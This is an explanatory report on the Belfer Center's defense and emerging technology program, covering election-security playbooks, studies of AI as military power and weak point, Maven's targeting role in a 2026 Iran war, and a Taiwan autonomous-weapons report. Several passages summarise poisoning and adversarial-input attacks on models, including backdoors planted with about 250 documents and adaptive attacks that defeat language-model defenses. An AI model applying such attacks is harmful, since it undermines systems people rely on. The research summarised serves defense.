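# The Belfer Center's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program and Its Work on Military AI

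## The program, its director, its fellows and its teaching

The Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program (DETS) is a research and teaching program at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, part of Harvard University's public policy school, Harvard Kennedy School. Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff to the US secretary of defense, founded DETS in summer 2023 and still directed it in spring 2026. Its researchers study defense policy and new technologies with military uses, including AI. Its staff also teach students and military officers who expect to work on those subjects in government.

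The Belfer Center is far older and broader than DETS. It marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2023, and its subjects range from nuclear weapons to the Arctic climate. Meghan O'Sullivan, a former deputy national security adviser, became its director in July 2023. According to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023*, members of the center published 78 research papers, reports and policy briefs that year. The report also lists 13 "research products" for DETS, a category that includes both short policy briefs and long reports, so the figure reflects how much the program published more than how deep the work was.

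Military AI means AI that armed forces use, and much of it is not part of a weapon. In the 1990s the US military used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan the movement of people and supplies. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, applied neural networks to surveillance data to recognize and classify possible targets. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help choose what to strike. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a different Belfer program, gives these examples and also discusses weapons that identify, select and attack targets with no operator supervising in real time. Even these weapons vary in how autonomous they are, and Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in October 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous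 Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, that lawmakers need to understand a weapon's degree of autonomy, not just whether it is autonomous. DETS's most direct work on military AI is a 2025 report on fully autonomous weapons for the defense of Taiwan.

### Mission and areas of work

According to the Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy* page, the program has a dual mission to advance "policy-relevant knowledge and strategy" on problems where security and emerging technology meet, and to prepare future leaders.

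The program works on defense policy, emerging technology, and the execution of strategy in government. Its defense work, which an earlier Belfer group, the Defense Project, used to cover, includes the future of European security and the plans and equipment needed to defend Taiwan. Its technology work covers space, AI, autonomous systems, digital currencies and synthetic biology. On the execution of strategy, Belfer says that good strategies, particularly those about technology, too often fail because officials implement them badly.

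AI is therefore one of many subjects that DETS covers. The program's questions are closer to those of a defense ministry deciding what to buy and what to permit than to those of an AI laboratory or AI safety group. Of the first ten events on the Belfer Center's *DETS Events* list, all from September and October 2023, five dealt with the war in Ukraine or European defense. One dealt with AI, a public seminar on the law and policy of lethal autonomous weapons. By 2025, technology had become more prominent. The Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities* lists first among DETS's achievements a new index that ranks countries in critical and emerging technologies, followed by research on autonomous systems and cybersecurity.

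### Rosenbach's career

Rosenbach began as an Army intelligence officer and commanded a unit that intercepted telecommunications to support US commanders in Bosnia and Kosovo. He later worked on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, where he led oversight of counterterrorism programs, and advised Senator Chuck Hagel on national security. According to a 2018 biography on file with the committee, he first worked at Belfer as executive director for research, before his years at the Pentagon.

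Rosenbach's years at the Defense Department explain most of what DETS does. According to the Belfer Center, he was deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy from 2011 to 2014. He then spent a year as assistant secretary for global security and homeland defense, a post that covered cyber operations, space and efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. From 2015 to 2017 he was chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ash Carter, and he helped create the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the Defense Digital Service. His Harvard Kennedy School faculty biography credits him with "establishing and managing" both, but it is not a neutral source, and both were initiatives of Carter's department.

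Rosenbach returned to Harvard in 2017 to co-direct the Belfer Center with Carter. He stepped down as co-director in June 2023 and started DETS that summer. The Kennedy School lists his seats on the secretary of state's International Security Advisory Board and the Pentagon's Defense Business Board as past appointments, but a Belfer biography that appears to be older lists them as current.

In early 2021, two years before DETS existed, Rosenbach gave alumni a talk that amounts to a rationale for the program. On the call, hosted by Harvard Kennedy School, he recalled a National Security Council meeting eight or ten years earlier about responses to cyberattacks. He said very few of the cabinet officials in the room understood how the internet worked. Digital currency and AI would be harder still, he said, and the government needed new people. ChatGPT had not yet been released, but he told the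 audience they had heard so much about AI and 5G that the two "now seem old school", and he spent the talk on semiconductors, digital finance and space instead. The program grew out of a general worry about officials' understanding of technology, including AI.

### The Defending Digital Democracy Project

Rosenbach's best-known work at Belfer before DETS was on elections. In 2016, hackers with suspected Russian backing stole and published tens of thousands of emails and files from people working on Democratic campaigns. Belfer launched the Defending Digital Democracy Project in response on July 18, 2017, according to Axios' *Robby Mook, Matt Rhoades work to protect voting from cyberattack* (2017). Rosenbach led the project and recruited as co-leaders Robby Mook, who had managed Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and Matt Rhoades, who had managed Mitt Romney's in 2012. Two other Kennedy School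 bodies, the Institute of Politics and the Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics, and Public Policy, co-sponsored it.

The team included the heads of security at Google and Facebook, according to the Belfer Center's *Defending Digital Democracy Project Aims to Protect Election Integrity*. Wu's *Facebook Sponsors Kennedy School Project to Protect Elections from Hackers*, published in the Harvard student newspaper, reports that Facebook also provided seed funding, which its security chief, Alex Stamos, announced in late July 2017. Facebook's role is relevant because the project later advised election officials on how to report false information to social media companies.

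The project made its first proposal within days of its launch. The Belfer Center's *Proposal for Bipartisan Political Information Sharing And Analysis Organization*, a memo dated July 29, 2017, suggested that the two parties set up a nonprofit to share warnings about hacking attempts, as companies in several industries already do. The project then turned mainly to playbooks, short practical manuals for people who are not security specialists.

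Mook, Rhoades and Rosenbach published the first of these, the *Cybersecurity Campaign Playbook*, in November 2017 for campaigns that cannot afford full-time security staff. The playbook describes risk as a threat (someone able and willing to attack) meeting a vulnerability (a weakness in the campaign), with the damage depending on what the attacker reaches. Since a campaign cannot get rid of foreign intelligence services, the playbook advises it to reduce its own weaknesses and protect most heavily the information that would do the most harm if leaked. Its example is the file of damaging facts that a campaign compiles about its own candidate, which should be kept in secure cloud storage with two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) and be open to only a few people. Documents that would do little harm if leaked can stay easier to reach.

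Five measures come first:

- build a culture in which staff take security seriously and watch for fraudulent emails
- use a large commercial cloud service in place of homemade systems
- require two-factor authentication, with an app or a physical key and not text messages
- use encrypted messaging for anything sensitive
- have a plan ready for a breach

Everything beyond that comes in two tiers, "good" for the minimum and "enhanced" for campaigns with more money. The estimated cost for a small campaign is a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

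In February 2018 the project turned from campaigns to election officials, with three guides meant to be used together. *The State and Local Election Cybersecurity Playbook* (Mook, Rhoades and Rosenbach, 2018) was the main one. Its central theme is that security depends on leadership before any product, because secretaries of state and local administrators set the tone. Route Fifty's *Shoring up defenses for the midterm elections* (2018) summarized the playbook's ten best practices. The first three are a security culture, central management of every device that touches the election process, and paper records of votes.

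The project's other two guides, both published by the Belfer Center in 2018, deal with what officials say in public after an attack. *The Election Cyber Incident Communications Coordination Guide* proposed that a national council of election officials act as the central point for communications during a cyber incident. The *Election Cyber Incident Communications Plan Template* gave states and counties a draft plan to adapt.

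A later playbook, circulating by December 2019, borrowed more openly from the armed forces. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described a training session at which the project urged officials to run election day with a "battle staff", a command structure in which everyone has a defined job and written procedures cover minor problems. In the playbook, the Belfer Center stressed sharing information within election teams and between local and state levels, which it thought could make a decentralized election system a strength.

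The last set dealt with false information rather than hacking. In September 2020 the project issued *The Election Influence Operations Playbook, Part 1*, an introduction to the subject for state and local officials. It leaves out most foreign propaganda and covers only the falsehoods common around elections that election officials are best placed to correct. *Part 2* is a response plan, with instructions and a sample email for reporting false posts to social media platforms.

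There is decent evidence that the project's materials were distributed, though this doesn't show how much anyone used them. In January 2018 the secretaries of state of Kentucky, a Democrat, and West Virginia, a Republican, emailed the campaign playbook to candidates in their states, according to the Belfer Center's *Bipartisan Secretaries in Kentucky & West Virginia Arm Candidates with Cybersecurity Playbook* (2018). By then the project had also held several tabletop exercises, in which election officials from both parties talked through a simulated attack. Two American organizations that support elections abroad, the National Democratic Institute (NDI) and the International Republican Institute, helped adapt the playbook for a European edition. A global edition, NDI's *The Cybersecurity Campaign Playbook* (2018), followed in May 2018. Cait Conley, once the project's executive director, became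 a senior adviser to the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps states protect their elections.

None of this shows that campaigns that received the playbook were harder to hack. Nobody appears to have compared campaigns that followed the advice with those that didn't, and the Kentucky and West Virginia story comes from Belfer's own press office. The measures are standard security practice, which is a better reason to trust them than the number of people who received the email.

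For the project, Rosenbach gathered former officials and people from industry, chose a specific reader with a job to do, and wrote down what that reader should do next. Belfer's description of DETS's research emphasizes "actionable recommendations", which suggests that he brought the same approach to the program.

### Teaching

Rosenbach's graduate course on emerging technology, IGA-250, covers the same five technologies as the program. According to the Harvard Kennedy School description, students gain only a basic understanding of the technologies themselves. They spend most of their effort on work a government office would ask for, such as drawing up national security strategies, policy options and plans for reducing risk, writing memos, giving briefings and doing simple financial analysis.

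He also teaches two courses through HarvardX, the university's online teaching arm, one on managing cyber risk and one on carrying out strategy in the public sector. The strategy course is open to anyone who pays, and Harvard lists it at five weeks and $1,600.

In 2023 DETS ran the National Security Fellowship, a ten-month program for serving military and intelligence officers from the United States and the other "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), whose intelligence services work closely together. The Department of Defense certified it as equivalent to a year at a senior service college, which prepares officers for the highest ranks. Fellows organized 18 events for the Kennedy School that year, where students, many of them future civilian officials, spent time with officers who might one day carry out their policies. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the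 US Space Force and a former fellow, came back to speak.

Other guests have included General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command; Jen Easterly, then director of CISA; and Mircea Geoană, then deputy secretary general of NATO. Two visits dealt with AI directly. Stephanie Nguyen, chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, spoke in February 2024 about how hard it is to regulate private AI development while keeping American firms competitive. Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed AI agents, new kinds of neural network and, in the words of one student, Diletta Milana, "alignment strategies at the human level". Belfer's short account does not explain this phrase.

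Students also do research for DETS. The Belfer Center's *Our Team* page for the program lists student researchers alongside faculty, staff and fellows. The practice is older than the program. Students in the election project worked directly with campaigns and local officials, and in 2023 two Kennedy School students, Bethan Saunders and Alex Cooper, wrote a paper on rules for state behavior in cyberspace for Belfer's Cyber Project, which Rosenbach also led. Some of the work in DETS reports may come from people still earning a master's degree, so a report's sources and reasoning deserve more attention than the Harvard name on the cover.

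### Senior fellows

DETS had three senior fellows in its 2025–26 intake, according to the Belfer Center (2025). Kathleen Hicks was deputy secretary of defense under President Biden and in August 2023 announced Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. Aditi Kumar was second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit, the office Rosenbach had helped set up. Thomas Kenney, a former Google executive and past adviser on the Defense Science Board, is chief executive of the technology company Tycho.AI. The Belfer Center (2026) presented its next group in September 2026 and assigned none of the new senior fellows to DETS.

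These three know how the Pentagon buys technology and why it so often buys slowly. None of them made a career in arms control or humanitarian law, the fields that supply many of the critics of autonomous weapons. This suggests that the program's writers are likely to hear colleagues' objections about procurement before objections from those fields, though it does not make the program's conclusions wrong.

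### The other emerging technology program at Belfer

Belfer has a separate program with a similar name, the Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy. J. Michael McQuade directs it, and it has its own fellows and agenda, which in 2025 covered AI, biosecurity, energy and supply chains. One of its initiatives, Move37, develops AI tools for negotiation and crisis management.

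*Code, Command, and Conflict* is about military AI but belongs to this program, not DETS. It came out of a Kennedy School study group organized by Anatoly Levshin, and Belfer posted it in December 2025. Mishra and colleagues argue that military AI can make it easier to start a war and leave less time to stop one from escalating, and that no binding international agreement yet governs it. One of their eleven recommendations is that states should halt development of any system that engineers cannot design to comply with international law.

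### Funding

Little is public about who pays for DETS. Belfer's descriptions of the program give no budget and name no donor. Belfer reports that the center as a whole receives gifts from the Belfer family, which it distributes through a New Initiatives Fund and an Innovations in National Security Fund. The second fund's name suggests it could support DETS, but Belfer does not say how much of either fund goes to any one program. The Kennedy School publishes the outside grants and contracts for each professor's projects, but that list excludes philanthropy and Harvard's own money, so it cannot fully show who funds DETS.

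The school also discloses its faculty's outside work. It reports that Rosenbach sits on the board of Bounce Imaging, which makes throwable cameras for police and soldiers, and consults for Genworth, a long-term care insurer.

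## Two earlier Belfer studies: AI as a source of military power and as a weak point

In July 2017 the Belfer Center published Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which treats AI as a coming source of national power. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) describes how an enemy can make the same technology fail. Both studies predate DETS. Together they raise the question of whether a defense ministry gains more by adopting AI quickly than it loses through the new weaknesses AI brings.

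### Allen and Chan's case for AI as a source of power

Allen and Chan wrote their study for Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. Rosenbach later interviewed Matheny on stage at Harvard, at an event listed on the Belfer Center's website as *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

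Allen and Chan's main claim in 2017 was that future progress in AI could transform national security as deeply as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology did. Each of those changed American strategy, budgets and how the government organized its armed forces and intelligence agencies. They expected AI to bring change through military, information and economic superiority.

They argued that AI would create new military capabilities and make old ones cheap. A drone that can deliver a package over a long distance can deliver a bomb, so a weak state or a terrorist group could acquire something like the precision strike capability that only rich countries had. Hacking campaigns that need teams of skilled people might become automated products sold on the black market. AI would therefore strengthen both the United States and many of its enemies.

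AI similarly both helps and threatens information superiority. It helps intelligence agencies collect and analyze far more data, but it also makes persuasive lies easier to produce, and Allen and Chan warned that forged audio and video would undermine trust in many institutions. In economics, they foresaw a possible new industrial revolution in which population would matter less to national power and a small country with a lead in AI could have influence well beyond its size.

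They drew their policy lessons from the history of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology:

- Radical technologies lead governments to consider radical policies. After 1945 Washington gave one person, the president, sole authority to start a nuclear war, and also considered handing atomic weapons to international control.
- Bans on useful weapons rarely last. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop bombs from the air, and by the First World War they were doing it. Allen and Chan thought military AI would be just as hard to resist, so they advised governments to manage the arms race.
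- Governments have to promote commercial technology and also restrain it. Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which fought Western pilots over Korea.
- Officials tend to sacrifice safety for performance unless the government sets formal safety goals and pays for them.
- A country's interests change as a technology gets cheaper. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because they were becoming easy for weaker states to make.

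The study sets three goals for American policy: keep the technological lead, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its 11 recommendations include war games about AI, more money for basic research, and a study of which uses of AI to restrict by treaty. Allen and Chan did not think the technology was safe to adopt as it stood, and they also wanted dedicated AI safety organizations in the defense and intelligence agencies and heavy investment in "counter-AI", meaning ways to defeat an enemy's AI and protect one's own.

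### How well the analogies hold

Armies took up AI much as they took up aircraft. Military pilots mostly flew reconnaissance before they flew bombing missions, and Project Maven began by analyzing drone video before it grew into a system that identifies possible targets. Both technologies also had large civilian markets. The comparison is weaker on reliability, because test pilots can find most of an aircraft's faults before a war starts, whereas a learned model can pass every test and still fail on a kind of input that nobody thought to test.

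The nuclear comparison is weaker still. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium from plants that inspectors can find and measure, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. Nuclear deterrence also depends on each side knowing roughly what the other's weapons can do, but a state cannot easily show a rival how good its targeting software is without helping the rival defeat it. The closest resemblance is that the largest models also need physical things that governments can control, in their case advanced chips and huge data centers.

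Cyber weapons are probably the nearest match, because they too are easy to copy and work in secret. Biological weapons are a less useful comparison, because they were easier to give up given their doubtful use on a battlefield, while software that finds targets is useful immediately.

The choice of cases is also a problem. All four technologies turned out to be transformative, so they can show what happens when a technology changes war but not how likely AI is to do so. A fairer sample would include technologies that military planners oversold. Allen and Chan were also at the high end of the range of opinion described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for Congress with the same title as their study. It found that a small number of analysts expected minimal impact, while most expected an effect that was at least evolutionary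 and perhaps revolutionary.

### Comiter's case for AI as a weak point

Comiter was a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard and a nonresident fellow at Belfer. He begins with the inflatable tanks that the Allies placed across the English Channel from Calais in 1944. German analysts searched aerial photographs for the shapes and markings of tanks, and the painted balloons had both, though nobody would have mistaken them for tanks up close. Comiter argues that machine learning has the same flaw, but worse, because far subtler changes can fool it.

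A learning algorithm that has to recognize stop signs starts with hundreds or thousands of pictures of them. It extracts the patterns of color and shape that the pictures share and stores them in a model, which checks new images for the same patterns. If the examples cover sun, shade and many angles, the model may do better than a person. But it has only a statistical association between patterns and a label, not a concept of a sign, and the association can fail when an image varies in a way that the examples did not.

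The model can work exactly as its designers intended and still be open to attack, because its training data are finite and an attacker can invent endless variations. A programmer who finds an ordinary software bug can usually correct it, but here there may be no mistake to correct. Neural networks are also hard to inspect, so an operator may not be able to tell an attack from poor performance.

Comiter divides the attacks into two kinds. An input attack changes what the system is shown. His main example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a self-driving car reads as a green light. That overstates the experiment he cites, in which Eykholt and colleagues (2018) got image classifiers to read altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They did not test a complete self-driving car, which has maps and other sensors. A poisoning attack happens earlier, while the model is learning.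 If an air force is training a system to detect enemy aircraft, the enemy could try to corrupt the training data so that the system misses certain planes.

His claim that these weaknesses are "fundamentally different" from ordinary cyberattacks needs some qualification. He partly qualifies it himself by noting that stealing or altering training data often involves ordinary hacking, so ordinary security helps. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) still treated the question as open in July 2022, when it held a workshop with Stanford. Experts there discussed how far standard cybersecurity processes could handle AI vulnerabilities (CSET 2023). Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the paper "pretty decent" in the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), but he disliked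 the term "AI attack" because security researchers call the subject adversarial learning.

Comiter thought the armed forces were especially exposed, for several reasons:

- Enemies capture equipment. Weapons that must work when communications are jammed carry their models on board, so a downed drone may give the enemy a copy.
- Military data are expensive to collect, which pushes services to share them. One corrupted dataset could then damage every system that relies on it.
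- Preparing the data takes so much labor that the military may use outside contractors, who are harder to supervise.
- A careful enemy would save an attack for a moment of great importance, so the first sign of trouble might be the worst failure.

Secrecy does not solve the problem either. Comiter notes that even if a country perfectly protected its collection of enemy aircraft radar signatures, the enemy could still build a similar collection because it owns the aircraft.

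### Suitability tests and compliance programs

Because he saw no complete technical fix, Comiter proposed deciding case by case how much to rely on AI. The criteria in his "suitability test" are how much value the system adds, how easy it is to attack, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost without it, and whether there are alternatives. The result can be full autonomy, AI under human supervision, or no AI.

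Comiter applies the test to software that removes extremist posts from a social network. Such a filter is easy to attack, but a successful attack leaves the network no worse off than having no filter, and people cannot review that many posts by hand, so AI passes the test. The radar system is also easy to attack, and he says AI may be a poor choice for it.

The test is the first step in a wider security compliance program, which Comiter modeled on the rules companies follow to protect card payments. Before building a system, its owners would check how they collect data and restrict who can share it. While building and running it, they would protect models and datasets as closely as passwords and watch for signs that somebody was preparing an attack. They would also write response plans and map which systems share data, so they would know at once what else a breach had affected. He wanted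 regulators to require the program for government systems, companies that sell AI to the government, and dangerous private uses.

He acknowledges that outside experts often check whether an AI system is fair by examining its data and model, and that publishing these makes the system easier to attack. He suggests letting a trusted third party do the audit in private.

The two studies overlap. Comiter also recommended that the United States develop attacks on enemy AI, which he compared to radar jamming, and use them to test its own systems. IARPA, which had commissioned the first study, later supported work on the weakness described in the second. *Policy Roundtable*, a discussion in the *Texas National Security Review*, names IARPA's TrojAI and SAILS programs in connection with data poisoning. The studies differ on how much to rely on AI before anyone can secure it. Allen and Chan see a rival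 getting ahead as the greater danger, while Comiter worries more that armed forces will hand a task to AI and discover its weakness in a war.

### What research since then has found

Research on both kinds of attack has mostly supported Comiter's warnings. On poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, considerably weakens the argument that very large datasets protect models by diluting the poison. The researchers trained language models of several sizes and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in all of them, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The flaw was harmless, a tendency to produce nonsense after a certain phrase, and the result may not extend to more dangerous behavior.

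Defenses against manipulated inputs have also done badly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses for language models against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time, though many had looked almost perfect in their designers' own tests.

This evidence shows that the weakness Comiter described exists in both image classifiers and the much more capable language models that armed forces now use. It does not show that an enemy has successfully used an attack that exploits it in a war.

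### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is the largest test so far of AI in targeting. Maven, now a product of the software company Palantir, also draws on satellites, radars and intelligence reports. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) adds that the military used AI to synthesize intelligence, help rank targets and put together strike packages.

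This strongly supports Allen and Chan's prediction that armed forces would find AI irresistible. It is weaker evidence that AI gave the United States a decisive advantage, because American air power was far superior to Iran's anyway. The number of strikes also gives little indication of whether each target was the right one.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan, who writes an openly partisan newsletter, was summarizing a September Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's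 headline mentions only AI. A French summary of the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Maven.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company's statement and the officials' account could both be true, because people can trust a result too much even when the software has processed old information correctly.

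The Pentagon had not released the review's findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The US military had also not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* appeared in September. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell what Maven showed its users that morning or what anyone checked before the launch. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

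Nothing in these accounts suggests that Iran tampered with Maven, so Minab is not an example of the attacks Comiter described. It fits a different warning in his paper, that leaders with an inflated idea of AI would replace people too early in order to save money or to "modernize". The reported staffing cuts also matter under his suitability test, because human analysts are the main alternative to automated targeting and the main check on it. Cutting them may have made the military more dependent on AI and made the AI's errors harder to catch.

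The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. That could work if the verifying system draws on newer or independent information, but it will probably make the same mistake if it relies on the same old imagery as the first system.

An earlier US campaign in Somalia offers little evidence that AI makes strikes more precise. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced Maven, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing does not prove that Maven caused the increase.

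On this evidence, the case for adopting AI quickly is good where errors do little harm and people can correct them, as in sorting reports or planning supplies. It is much weaker for choosing targets, where the benefit is mainly speed and a mistake can kill the children in a school. A war against China or Russia would be a harder test of both arguments, because speed would matter more and the enemy would be better able to carry out the attacks Comiter feared.

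### Which forecasts held

Allen and Chan were right about forgery, since convincing fake audio and video are now cheap to make. Their forecast about hacking has also largely come true. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Cheap long-range drones have also spread to weaker states and armed groups, though many navigate by satellite and need little AI. Their prediction about small countries has been less accurate, because the cost of building leading models has favored the United States and China. It is too early to judge whether AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons.

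Comiter's technical forecast held up better than his policy proposal. He wanted the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to run the military compliance program, but the Pentagon folded that center into a new office in 2022. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the mandatory rules he had in mind. It requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against poisoned data and manipulated inputs. However, those duties have not yet taken effect, and the act exempts military systems.

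## The 2025 report on fully autonomous weapons for the defense of Taiwan

Rosenbach, Ethan Lee and Bethany Russell wrote *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (2025), DETS's most detailed work on military AI. They argue that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan against China. They also think that these weapons are at least five years away, that no president is likely to use them against a Chinese blockade, and that building them could start an arms race that favors China.

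The report defines a fully autonomous weapon as a military system that, once activated, can carry out its mission without human intervention. The Pentagon's wider definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The Navy's Aegis system, which can track and engage incoming threats with minimal human input, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition already, so the five-year estimate makes sense only under the report's narrower one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for the Pentagon to update its definitions.

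Much of the report concerns Replicator, a Pentagon drone program to which the authors have ties. The Defense Innovation Unit, which Rosenbach helped create, coordinated the program, and DETS later took on two of Replicator's leaders, Kathleen Hicks and Aditi Kumar, as senior fellows. The authors' praise for Replicator's progress therefore deserves more doubt than their warnings.

### Why jamming favors autonomy

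Chinese military doctrine calls for cyberattacks and jamming against an enemy's communications, satellites and GPS. A remotely piloted drone is of little use once it loses contact with its pilot. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, can fly on but cannot pick a new target if the first has gone. The report concludes that the United States needs weapons that can choose targets without an operator when jamming makes communication impossible. Its evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming and false GPS signals made drones less effective from late summer 2024 and Ukrainian forces went back to guiding some drones by wire.

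They also want weapons in large numbers. War games suggest that the United States could lose dozens of ships in a war over Taiwan and run out of long-range munitions within a week. One of the main U.S. anti-ship missiles costs $3 million, takes two years to produce and fits only two types of aircraft. Attritable weapons, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them, could operate closer to China and force it to spread its defenses.

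### A blockade or an invasion

According to the report, China would probably begin with a blockade. Coast guard ships would stop and inspect merchant vessels under new "customs" rules while the navy waited nearby. Beijing would hope to force unification without a shooting war.

The 2025 report predicts that the president would keep fully autonomous weapons out of such a crisis. Crewed ships and remotely piloted drones can already watch the area and escort merchant ships. Programmers would struggle to make a weapon that is neither too aggressive nor too passive. A threat to let weapons fire on their own deters only if Beijing believes it, and Chinese ships might test it gradually. Semi-autonomous systems could still gather intelligence or lay smart mines.

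In an invasion, China would jam communications, fire some of its roughly 1,000 mobile short-range missiles, which can reach Taiwan in eight minutes, and send troops across the strait. The report calls for full autonomy in this scenario, but its only worked example is a smaller battle for Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island less than four kilometers from the mainland. Two types of drone from Replicator, the Altius-600 and the C-100, would jam the attackers, bomb them and carry supplies to the defenders. The report acknowledges that Kinmen would almost certainly fall to a large enough force, but says the drones would increase the attackers' losses.

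The example does little to support the report's case, because the armed drones in it take orders from Taiwanese commanders. It also contains a mistake, since it lists the C-100's maximum payload as five kilograms and then describes the drone dropping 13-kilogram explosives.

A Chinese blockade is a bigger problem for the report's argument than the report acknowledges. The report assumes that US intelligence would reveal whether China planned a blockade or an invasion, but also warns that Washington would have less time to notice a blockade turning into an invasion, because Chinese warships would already be at sea. The weapons would have to be in the region beforehand, where they might look like preparation for an attack. War games that start with a blockade and escalate, played with and without the autonomous weapons, would show whether having those weapons nearby helps.

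### What full autonomy would require

Rosenbach, Lee and Russell rank weapons by level of autonomy, up to level five. They put the Switchblade, a drone that explodes on its target, at level two or three at most, because an operator programs the target in advance and can call off the attack while communications last. People decide when and how to use a level-five weapon, but it needs no guidance after that. It would have to navigate, cooperate with other drones, attack, and obey the law and its commander's orders, all while an enemy tried to fool it. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell also want it to infer people's intentions from their behavior and work out what is causing a battle to change, which human officers often get wrong.

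Jamming alone does not create a need for so much independence, because an operator can decide before launch what kind of ship a weapon may attack, in which area and for how long. Homing torpedoes have tracked targets on their own since the Second World War. The report's case for level four or five also depends on the claim that the battle would change too fast for instructions given in advance.

Training the model for such a weapon starts with satellite images, radar signals, and the sounds and heat that Chinese ships give off. Much of this data would come from watching Chinese exercises. People label the data and rotate, crop or distort images so the model learns to handle varied conditions. The model then practices on new examples while a targeting expert corrects it. Since much of the data is classified, the model is too, and only people with security clearances can work on it.

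Exercises cannot supply enough data on a full-scale war, so the authors suggest making synthetic data with a generative adversarial network. One part, the generator, produces fake data, such as a radar image of a ship. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the fakes from real data. Both learn from the results, and the fakes get better. The authors warn that any flaws in synthetic data would be amplified. The method is also limited by the real examples collected, since the discriminator can compare fakes only with those. If they all come from exercises, the generator may only learn to imitate data from exercises. China also controls what its exercises reveal, so it could try to mislead the model, much as in the poisoning attacks Comiter described.

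The survey of AI methods was already dated in 2025. It covers generative adversarial networks and three other designs but leaves out transformers, the design behind today's large language models.

A weapon that cannot communicate with a distant data center has to carry its own computer and power. The report gives the example of a 20-kilogram drone with six rotors and a 6-kilogram battery that stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram, or 1,500 watt-hours in total. If flying and computing use 3,000 watts, the battery lasts half an hour. At 50 kilometers an hour, the drone travels 25 kilometers, a fraction of the width of the Taiwan Strait. An experimental Chinese battery that stores 711 watt-hours per kilogram would extend the range to about 71 kilometers.

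This example mostly shows how much power hovering takes. Small onboard AI computers typically draw tens of watts, so nearly all of the 3,000 watts would go to keeping the drone in the air. Winged drones and boats can go much farther on the same energy.

### Five years away, with 2027 in mind

The report plans around 2027 because US officials often say China wants to be able to invade by then. Five years from the report's publication is 2030, which is consistent with the earlier date because the report treats 2027 as a benchmark and describes an attack as more likely after it. But in the period described as most urgent, the United States would have only less autonomous drones, which the report says are becoming less effective.

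"Necessary" is also a strong word for weapons that the report does not predict will change the military balance in the near term. The report does not compare them with other things the same money could buy, such as more missiles, mines or wire-guided drones, and it would have to do so to justify the word. War games that gave each option the same budget would be a fair test.

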